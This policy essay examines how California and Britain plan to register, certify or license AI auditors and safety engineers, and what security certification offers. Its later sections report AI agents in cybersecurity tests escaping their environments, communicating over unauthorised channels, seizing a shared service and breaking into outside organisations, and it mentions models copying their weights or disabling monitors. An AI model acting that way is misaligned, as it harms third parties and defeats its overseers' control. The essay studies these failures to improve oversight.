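An auditor can be a person, a partnership or a corporation that assesses a system on behalf of a third party. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

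### What auditors must file and keep

Auditors pay an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and give California's Government Operations Agency the following information:

- their business name, contact details and the California laws under which they conduct audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations they hold
- a description of themselves and their services in at most 500 words
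- a standard operating procedure, which cites the standards they apply and explains the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid

The agency publishes this information, and auditors have 90 days to report important changes. The operating procedure could be the most useful item, because other specialists could use it to judge the methods. However, auditors may redact trade secrets, and those who make no claims about validity do not have to justify any.

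After each audit, the auditor gives the client a signed report. It covers the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own safety rules. It must also state what the auditor did not assess and where access or evidence was missing. This matters because a clean result means little if the auditor never saw the model that customers use.

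AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish audit reports or send them to the state. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could later compare an audit with what went wrong. Researchers would need such records to find out which auditors do good work, as they did with doctors, but the auditors will keep them in their own files. In Britain, the NCSC collects many penetration testers' reports.

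### The twelve-month rule

Press accounts of the law differ on a 12-month limit on moving between auditors and their clients, probably because legislators changed it. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law drops the first ban and narrows the second.

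Under the final text, an auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the preceding 12 months, the client employed that person in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. For example, an engineer who ran a laboratory's safety tests until March 2029 could not help audit those tests before March 2030. A payroll employee who left the laboratory at the same time could join the audit at once, unless another tie would impair the auditor's independence.

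Individual auditors may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a client while they are working on its audit, but they can apply as soon as they finish. An auditor who hopes to work at a laboratory next year therefore has a reason to avoid offending it now. The discarded ban would have weakened that incentive.

The law also bars auditors from evaluating systems or controls they helped design or run, and from accepting work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Their ordinary fee does not count as such an interest.

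AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants know a great deal about independence and evidence, but their licence examinations were not designed to show whether someone can tell a sound test of a language model from a bad one, so their firms would need other specialists for that.

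### A register without a test of competence

AB 1405 requires no examination, degree or minimum experience. Auditors must list the relevant certifications they hold, but an auditor with none can still register. The auditing firm must ensure that the people it assigns "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" for the job. It must also follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist.

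Requiring competence of the team as a whole is sensible, because few people understand both privacy law and how neural networks work internally. The weakness is that the firm judges its own team, so an outsider would usually learn of a misjudgement only after a complaint. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or retaliate against those who do. The agency may then investigate, and it can remove a firm from the register after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

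A firm whose staff have designed model evaluations for five years can register, and so can one whose staff have just finished an online course in AI safety. Both must display their registration numbers in advertisements. The agency's website must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement, but the law does not require this warning in advertisements. Many customers will probably take an official number as a sign of approval.

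Registration in California has the legal force of a licence, because unregistered work is illegal, but it does not include the competence check that a licence normally requires. British drone flyers, by contrast, must pass a theory test. Californians will get a list of auditing firms, a place to complain and a signed report that somebody can later examine, but they cannot conclude from a firm's registration that its auditors would notice a dangerous flaw.

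The list of certifications won't help readers much unless they know what each one means. A firm could list a certificate of completion beside a certification that took years to earn, and AB 1405 does not specify which credentials are relevant. The agency could fix this without a new law, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. If an accepted examination for AI safety engineers existed, the agency could make it part of California law this way.

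### The voluntary tier

SB 813 comes closer to testing competence, though it does so for organisations. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if it has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants submit their qualifications, their proposed tests and methods, and documents the agency can use to verify their claims.

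The agency must write the detailed criteria and at least consider whether an applicant has staff with sufficient technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of its clients' control. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons that include doubts about competence, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance.

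Before settling the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could decide what "sufficient technical expertise" means in practice. They might accept a personal certification as evidence of it, which would give engineers a reason to take an examination, something most engineers never had with the American software engineering licence.

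According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for the assessments themselves, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for safety. The enacted law focuses mainly on who is fit to carry them out.

SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo any audit. Their main incentive to do so is a clause on lawsuits over harm caused by AI, which makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against a company, for instance if the auditor reported a flaw and the company released the system anyway.

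### The executive order and the November report

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. AB 1405 had given the agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register, and SB 813 until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for IVOs. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order requires the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 and key work on the register by 1 December 2027. Unregistered audits remain legal until January 2029, so auditors may be able to register about 13 months before they have to.

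The order also convened four experts to advise on stronger rules. The proposals they had to consider included placing IVOs inside the laboratories of leading AI companies, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report after consulting the experts and the state's emergency services office, and Newsom released it on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit how AI models are used to design their own successors.

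According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs), with power to revoke the licence of any that lack independence or technical expertise. It also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own.

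These proposals would turn the voluntary tier into a licence, but for firms rather than individuals. They need new legislation, which lawmakers could propose from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but CalMatters quotes no similar promise from him about licensing auditors.

### Britain's plan to start with people

The British government also wants customers to be able to trust outside auditors, but its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts with the individual practitioner. Assurance is the British term for measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, and it includes audits. The roadmap considers three ways to improve the quality of assurance: a professional body could certify or register the people who do the work, a certifier could check the processes they use, or an accreditation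 body could check the firms that employ them.

The British government chose professional certification as the most promising place to start, because checking processes or firms requires agreed technical standards, and those for AI assurance are still immature. It plans for a consortium of professional bodies and other organisations to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a framework of the skills and competencies that practitioners need. A certification or registration scheme could then build on both.

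This order makes sense because a certified process may soon be out of date where methods change every few months, while a capable person can adopt a better one. People also keep their credentials when they change jobs, so a new firm with three certified auditors could show customers those credentials before it had a long record of its own.

But certifying people also requires agreed standards, and a skills framework is only a first step towards them. A framework might list "designs valid tests" as a skill without giving assessors a way to check whether a particular test is valid.

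Personal certification also omits matters that only a firm can control, such as whether one client provides most of the firm's income. Britain's CHECK scheme addresses this by setting requirements for both companies and individual testers. California could reach a similar arrangement by accepting personal certifications when it judges a firm's expertise.

### Who pays the evaluator

Even a competent auditor may hesitate to report bad news to a paying customer. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators who want companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

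SB 813 allows IVOs to accept market rates from the companies they assess but forbids any payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. The hope of being hired again the next year can still encourage an IVO to report favourably.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, compares AI audits with bond ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, sellers of bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. A developer could do the same with audits. Suppose three auditors are all honest, but each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives the model a clean report is

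1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

or 66 per cent. Neither Californian law would stop the developer from advertising the clean report and keeping the others private.

Lenient AI auditors may be harder to detect than lenient credit rating agencies. Bonds default often enough for investors to eventually discover that an agency's ratings were too generous, but catastrophic AI failures may be too rare to reveal that an audit was too lenient.

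Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea the AI company Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then have less reason to write favourable reports to win more work, provided that companies did not also choose their evaluators. Having the state assign auditors, as suggested in California's November report, would take that choice away from companies.

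Evaluators depend on AI companies for access to models as well as for money. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free model usage to investigate the part OpenAI's agents played in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Few evaluators could have paid for the same work themselves, but METR's reliance on OpenAI does not show that it softened its findings.

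In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They urged the leading companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. A company would then find it harder to punish one group for a critical report, and the groups could check one another's results.

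Some of the signatories would gain work from such rules, but that is no reason to dismiss them. Jefferson Public Radio reports demands for independence and access. Meeting these would make it easier for good evaluators to speak freely, but a company or regulator would still have to identify them.

### How closely an auditor has looked

Access also affects what a customer can conclude from an audit. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises the four AI assurance levels that he and colleagues at 27 other institutions have proposed.

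| Level | Time | Access to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | Limited non-public information |
| 2 | Months | More internal information, including interviews with staff |
| 3 | Years | Nearly all internal information |
| 4 | Years, with continuous auditing | All internal information |

The proposal urges developers of the most advanced models to obtain a level 1 audit immediately and a level 2 audit within a year. At level 2, an auditor might find that a company had published only its best test results or was ignoring its own policies. A level 4 audit is meant to detect deliberate deception.

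A reader who sees "level 1" on a report would know it does not prove that the company hid nothing. But the levels describe time and access, and a poor auditor could spend years inside a company and still choose the wrong tests. An employer or regulator would need to know the auditors' competence as well as the audit's level.

### Whether to make audits compulsory

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's present law by requiring large AI developers to have independent audits. This creates steady demand for auditors and perhaps for credentials, but companies will need auditors even if there aren't enough competent ones.

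The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, argues that compulsory outside audits are premature while no settled standards for them exist. Its members have an interest in delay because they would pay for the audits, but the objection is reasonable. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones are available. Computer scientists made a similar argument against licensing software engineers.

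Waiting also has a drawback, because standards rarely improve unless people use them and find their faults. A government could first require companies to give auditors access and disclose the limits of each audit, and postpone a pass-or-fail judgement until specialists agree on what should count as a pass.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries instead that organisations that commission an assessment only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan expects the opposite, because companies that test voluntarily can do so just for show, to reassure the public, and strong legal requirements can prevent this.

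Both could be right about different companies. A developer that would have hidden its problems may do somewhat more under a legal duty, while one that used to invite tough criticism may start doing only what the law requires. Jefferson Public Radio reports no data on which effect is larger. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work, which would at least make a minimal audit easier to recognise.

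O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues also warn in their guidelines for policymakers that a proper evaluation can require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Auditors should examine a company's internal incentives too. No single exam could cover all of this in depth, so a regulator that wanted certified auditors would have to decide which skills every member of an audit team needs and which can be left to specialists.

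## Which parts of security certification carry over to AI safety

A regulator that wanted certified AI auditors could copy much of the certification system used in information security, where certifying bodies have examined people for three decades even though attackers keep changing their methods. The parts that only govern how a certifying body behaves would work unchanged. Others depend on things AI safety doesn't have yet, such as agreed answers and a large pool of experienced people.

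| Part | What the earlier cases do | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job task analysis | ISC2 and the designers of the software engineering licence surveyed practitioners | Changed | Practitioners know what they do, but not yet which of it prevents harm |
| Body of knowledge | The CISSP has eight stable domains; software engineers took years to compile theirs | Changed | The statistics and the security rules are settled, but much about models' behaviour is not |
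| Question format | The CISSP relies on set answers; the OSCP uses planted weaknesses | Works for settled facts, fails for judgement | Experts disagree about the best answer to the hardest questions |
| Cut score | Certified people imagine a barely competent candidate | Changed | The arithmetic works, but judges have no shared picture of that candidate |
| Experience | The CISSP requires five years; railway signalling requires logged and observed work | Changed | Few people have five years, and security work teaches only part of the job |
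| Ethics code | ISC2's members accept four canons | As it is | Duties to the public and to employers are much the same |
| Renewal | ISC2 revises its examinations every three years, and holders collect credits | Fails | Models change too much in three years |
| Withdrawal | ISC2 and OffSec can take the credential away | As it is for misconduct, fails for poor judgement | Cheating is easy to define, but bad judgement is not |
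| Outside accreditation | An accreditor checks the certifying body against ISO/IEC 17024 | As it is | The standard applies to any occupation |

The parts of security certification that carry over unchanged don't specify what keeps a system safe, so they can't make up for weaknesses in the rest of the certification. For example, an accreditor could approve an AI safety examination that has flawless records but the wrong questions.

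Ethics codes are easy to adopt but may change little. Hadley cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues had students and professionals review the ACM's code of ethics. Reviewing it made no difference to their answers in 11 software scenarios. But the experiment only tested the effect of reading a code, and people who could lose a title for breaking one might take it more seriously.

Withdrawing certification works best against people who cheat. To withdraw it for incompetence, a certifying body has to show that the work fell below an accepted standard and that the certified person did it. AI safety has few such standards, and Hadley notes that people can rarely trace an AI incident to a single team member.

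### What a survey of practitioners can miss

A job task analysis assumes that people who do a job know which parts of it matter. Penetration testers learn this from the weaknesses they find. But a survey of physicians in 1800 would have led to an exam with many questions on bloodletting, because they did it often and most of them believed it worked. A survey of AI safety engineers could likewise favor practices that are common but ineffective.

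AI safety engineers have likewise seen too few rare and severe harms to learn which precautions prevent them. Yu and colleagues found that most AI safety test sets cover only risks the designers had already defined. A survey would record this as normal practice, and an examination based on the survey would teach newcomers to do the same.

Averaging the replies also works against rare specialisms. The survey for the software engineering licence kept items that scored at least 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. Suppose 20 of 400 respondents study models' internal activity and give that task a 4, while the other 380 never do it and give it a 1. The average is

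(20 × 4 + 380 × 1) / 400 = 1.15

and the task disappears from the examination, even if it turns out to be the only way to catch a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

The result depends heavily on whom the organisers ask. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community of non-profits that mainly fear risks to human existence, and notes that many of their premises remain "hotly contested". Their staff would probably rank tests for dangerous abilities above tests of a shop's refund agent, and the shop's engineers would do the opposite. Cihon and colleagues warn that certification schemes may have to take sides on such questions and "cannot please everyone".

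A panel could start instead with documented failures and ask which task, done well, would have caught each one. For the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the task might be measuring whether each round of training makes the model agree with users more often. This would at least connect each task to some harm, but it would miss precautions against failures that haven't happened yet. The panel would have to add some tasks based on argument alone and say so openly.

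### Questions without an agreed answer

Multiple-choice questions need a best answer that experts accept, and many AI safety questions have one. For example, experts agree that 300 trials without a failure are too few to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.

In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week investigation of AI development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to help from AI. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

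An examiner who asked candidates for the main cause of the acceleration would have no answer to mark them against. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because, Mother Jones reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. AI safety engineers often have to advise on releases using evidence of about this quality.

The usual screening of trial questions would make the problem worse. If experts are evenly divided between two answers, strong candidates will be too. If, say, 48 per cent of strong candidates and 45 per cent of the weakest choose the official answer, the psychometrician removes the question because it barely separates the two groups. After a few rounds, the examination would consist mostly of vocabulary and arithmetic, which would make it more reliable but less valid.

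A small field also has trouble trying out exam questions. If only 60 people answer each question, the margin of error on its difficulty is nearly 13 percentage points, so a certifying body could easily mistake a hard question for an average one. Written answers and practical work avoid some of these problems but are harder to mark.

### Who has the experience

An engineer with five years' experience in AI safety started before ChatGPT came out and spent the first of those years on far less capable models. A strict five-year rule would leave a certifying body with few candidates and almost no examiners. Endorsement by an existing member would be weaker evidence than it is in security, because the field is so small that the endorser will often be a colleague or friend.

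Accepting security experience instead would enlarge the pool. Security specialists learn to expect that somebody will try whatever the designer forbade, to limit access before trouble starts and to preserve evidence afterwards, all of which helps with an AI agent. But someone with ten years in security could still be a beginner at judging from 3,000 test conversations how a model will behave in the next million, or at noticing that a training method rewards the wrong behaviour, because security work gives little practice in either.

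Years of experience are a poor measure of competence where feedback is slow. A penetration tester finds out within days whether an attack worked, but an engineer who wrongly clears a model may never learn of the mistake and can repeat it for five years. The railway signalling scheme, which uses logbooks and observed work, is a better example to follow. An AI safety candidate might have to submit three evaluations she designed and one safety case she reviewed, each with another engineer's criticism.

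### Three years of change

One way to judge whether ISC2's three-year cycle would be fast enough is METR's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability, such as 50 per cent. If the horizon doubles every d months, three years multiply it by

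2^(36/d)

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. The table compares this with the earlier figure of about four months and with two longer estimates that METR (2026) gave in January.

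| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in three years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | METR in January, all models since 2019 | 5.6 | 48-fold |
| 130.8 days | METR in January, models since 2023 | 8.4 | 330-fold |
| 4 months | Earlier rate, as Faisal gives it | 9 | 512-fold |
| 3.6 months | Latest rate, as Faisal gives it | 10 | 1,024-fold |

At the latest rate of progress, if a model can complete one-hour tasks when the examination comes out, its successors would be able to complete 1,000-hour tasks, about six months of full-time work, by the time the next edition replaces it.

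That is an extrapolation, and small errors in the doubling time compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of METR's analysis, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. Changing the latest doubling time by 10 per cent in either direction would still put the three-year growth anywhere from about 550-fold to 2,200-fold. Equal multiples also do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

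A more serious doubt is that METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam estimates from company data that models complete real research tasks with 80 per cent reliability only up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

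OpenAI's own estimates still show rapid change. Its agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March 2026, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Even without the higher success rate, doubling task length every seven months would increase it about 35-fold in three years. Growth at 80 per cent reliability may be slower, but a three-year cycle looks too long on any of these figures.

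Some questions go out of date more slowly. For example, the number of failure-free trials needed to support a given failure rate will be the same in 2029. But the right answers may change for questions about how long an agent can safely work before a person checks it, or whether a weaker model can monitor a stronger one.

Speeding up the whole process isn't practical. At the latest rate, a certifying body would need a new examination about every seven months to keep growth between editions to fourfold, but the software engineering licence took two and a half years to go from its first panel to its first sitting. Cihon and colleagues suggest sunset provisions, which end a scheme unless somebody updates its criteria. A certifying body could apply the same idea to individual questions, giving each an expiry date that depends on what current models can do.

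Keeping certified engineers up to date is a larger problem than updating the exam questions. If AI safety engineers, like CISSPs, never had to retake an exam, someone certified in 2026 could be signing off models in 2036 without being tested again. Certified engineers would need to pass a short new test, probably every year, on the material that goes out of date.

### Unknown attackers and unknown systems

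Security specialists could fairly reply that their field can't fully specify its problems either. Employers still ask for the CISSP, even though nobody can list next year's attacks. If examiners can test security staff without knowing which attacks they will face, they should also be able to test engineers who work with unpredictable models.

Security specialists may not know what method an attacker will use, but the owner of a system can usually state what must not happen. Suppose only three people may read a payroll database. A defender who enforces that rule can block attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the rule restricts the result, whatever the method. If a fourth person reads the database, everyone agrees that something went wrong. Examiners can therefore write questions with firm answers about threats they can't foresee.

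A shop's refund agent is different because it has permission to pay refunds. Proper and improper refunds use the same permission and leave the same kind of log entry. Whether a refund is proper depends on what the customer said and what the shop would have wanted, and nobody has written down what the shop would want for every possible complaint. The system's own behavior is uncertain even when there is no attacker.

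Security rules still help with AI agents. If a shop caps each refund at £50 and its AI agent pays 1,000 refunds a day, improper refunds cost at most about £5 a day when one in 10,000 is improper, and £5,000 when one in ten is. But the shop can't tell from the cap how often refunds are improper.

This distinction has limits, because security also deals with harm done through permitted actions. A fraudster may persuade an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice, or a disloyal employee may misuse access she needs for her work. Security teams respond by requiring a second approval, keeping logs and looking for odd patterns, and they can do the same with an AI agent. These controls are somewhat weaker for AI agents, because a second copy of a model approving the first copy's payment may well share its error, which is rare with two clerks.

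Some of the worst outcomes in AI safety are easy to forbid in advance, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server or switching off the software that monitors it. In these cases, engineers can treat the model as the attacker, and security methods and many security exam questions apply almost unchanged.

The distinction holds best for harm a model can do within its permissions, such as flattering a user into a ruinous decision or giving a subtly wrong answer to a safety researcher. An AI safety examination could therefore borrow much of its material on containment from security, but would need new material on judging how a model behaves within its permissions. In their reply, the security specialists also assume that certification has made systems safer from unknown attackers, which nobody has shown.

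### Whether results could validate the certificate

Cihon and colleagues compared several kinds of AI certification in 2021. They rated certification of individuals as medium for feasibility, but low for how accurately the credential would describe its holders and how well its criteria would serve their purpose. No other kind received two low ratings. They argued that knowledge of technical methods quickly goes out of date and that moral character is hard to test.

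The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The two schemes for individuals they examined were a two-day executive course, which had not yet run, and Finland's introductory civics course on AI. Both lead to certificates of completion, so the low ratings are weak evidence about a demanding examination with regular retesting. Cihon and colleagues thought that continuing audits or education could keep such credentials current. They also advised schemes to emphasise lasting criteria, such as ethics training for developers. Since reading the ACM's code changed people's decisions so little, that advice needs testing before anyone relies on it.

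Comparing examination results with later work, as researchers did for physicians, would be better evidence. Researchers lack the outcomes to do this for catastrophic harm from AI, but they could use more common outcomes instead. They could give engineers systems with known flaws to find, or ask them to predict a model's failure rate before release and compare the prediction with three months of logs after release.

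Studies of this kind could be much smaller than the medical ones. Suppose certified engineers find a serious flaw in 70 per cent of reviews and similar uncertified engineers in 60 per cent. By the formula used for hospital deaths, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] / 0.1² ≈ 353

reviews, compared with about 65,000 hospital stays. Thirty-five or so engineers could supply that many by doing ten reviews each, though a real study would need more, because one engineer's reviews tend to resemble one another.

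A test that uses known flaws can include only those that somebody has already thought of. Predictions about released systems would be a harder test, but the companies own the logs and may regard them as trade secrets, much as Anthropic did with the evidence in METR's report. Several people also share most release decisions, so each engineer would have to write down a separate prediction before the team met. If the study took three years, hardly anyone would still use the models covered by the examination it validated.

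### What compulsory certification would cost

The lack of such evidence matters most if a government turns the credential into a licence. Hadley quotes Mittelstadt, who calls it a "regulatory oddity" that governments license professions that serve the public but not the one that builds systems to replace them. Her examples of licensed jobs include estate agents and city bus drivers.

Economists tend to be less enthusiastic about licensing. It keeps out people who can't or won't meet the requirements, which raises wages for licensed workers and prices for their customers. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others don't. It estimates that licensing reduced the combined value that workers and customers gained from an occupation by about 12 per cent. Customers did value licensed workers more,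 but this offset only about four fifths of the increase in prices. Workers bore most of the loss, because higher wages did not fully compensate them for the training.

*Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, a 2015 White House report, concluded that most research had found no improvement in quality or public safety from licensing, but cautioned that quality is hard to measure.

These findings may not apply fully to AI safety. Someone who hires a licensed decorator gets most of the benefit of good work, so what she will pay is a reasonable guide to its value. A dangerous AI model can harm people who never bought or used it, and a licence that prevented even a little of that harm could be worth a high price.

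The drawbacks, however, would be immediate. If 1,000 engineers each spent 200 hours preparing for an examination, the field would lose 200,000 hours, or roughly 100 years of full-time work, and capable newcomers without the required experience would have to wait to qualify. Voluntary certification would let uncertified people keep working, unless large customers began to require the credential, as the US Department of Defense once did with the CISSP and similar certifications.

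## A body of knowledge for AI safety engineering

Any examination in AI safety engineering needs a list of topics to cover. A survey of practitioners would mostly record what they already do, but reports of failures can supplement the survey. Several AI companies published reports about their own tests in 2026.

### The critical incident technique

*The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes a way to build a job description from cases of success and failure. Flanagan was a psychologist who had worked on selecting aircrew in the Second World War. Investigators ask people who saw the work for specific occasions when someone's action clearly helped or harmed the result. They record what led up to the action, what the person did and what followed. They need details such as "the pilot took off on a four-hour flight without checking the fuel", rather than general verdicts such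 as "the pilot had poor judgement". They then group similar incidents, and each group becomes a requirement of the job. They can stop collecting incidents when new ones no longer add groups.

*The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recommends using the technique to complement task analysis. A task list for nurses might include "gives medicines". Incidents could show that the hard part is noticing when a doctor has prescribed ten times the right dose.

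The technique has known weaknesses. People forget incidents, remember recent ones best and may leave out embarrassing ones, and the technique captures little about routine work. Computer logs help with the memory problem in the 2026 cases, but the companies wrote most of the accounts of their own mistakes. All the cases also come from cybersecurity tests, so they can't show what an engineer needs to know about other problems, such as a chatbot that flatters its users.

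### What people missed in the tests of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report shows that people had been missing problems for about two months.

The test had 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. Its creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed over an unauthorised channel. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there:

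(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for a shared software service. During training, it had rewarded some answers that models reached through unintended shortcuts, and it did not measure how much this behavior had grown until after the break-in.

Staff had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June on-call staff traced a monitoring alarm to the test but advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, although incident leaders still did not realise how much the agents were communicating. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

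OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the observations in May, the alarm of 27 June, and the decisions before 7 July that could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI describes the observations and the alarm in its own report, and it engaged other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

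OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, found suspicious ones and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's models had reached the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had built the test environments, and the two firms had misunderstood each other about whether the environments had internet access.

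Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have taken precautions such as checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during them and reading more transcripts afterwards. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access but not which systems belonged to the exercise. Its first review left out some transcripts, and in August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

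Flanagan's technique needs examples of success as well as failure. Anthropic's decision to stop its tests on 23 July and OpenAI's decision to continue on 27 June make a useful pair, and they suggest a requirement that engineers stop a test whose behaviour they cannot explain.

Irregular had also tested models for Meta and Google. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers invented a company name for a test and checked it, but missed that the name matched a real, little-known domain. The firm usually has to finish its evaluations within 48 to 72 hours. It now wants to recheck names before every run, because people constantly register new domains.

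Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also questioned how the company authorises weaker safeguards during tests. A supplier's mistake does not answer that question, because a developer still has to decide which safeguards to switch off.

Irregular told Google about the Gemini cases at the end of July. Google held that it did not have to disclose them publicly because the model had stopped itself, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google confirmed the cases in September, after press reports, though it says the three affected companies had been told. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the seemingly separate failures were largely one problem at one supplier.

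Even Irregular's account is incomplete. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that the account omits the total number of incidents. Irregular also traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios.

These cases point to tasks in most of the eight domains below. The other tasks are based on argument, because no public incident has yet shown what happens when someone does them badly.

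### Hazard analysis

A safety engineer lists the ways a system, or a test of it, could hurt someone, and estimates how severe and how common each harm would be. She reviews the list whenever the model or its surroundings change. The methods come from functional safety, but she also needs to know how people use and misuse AI systems. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

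Safety engineers agree that a failure rate means little without the severity of the failures and people's exposure to them. How to grade severity is less clear. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 AI safety test sets distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. Just two of the 210 look for unforeseen risks, and there is no accepted method for doing so.

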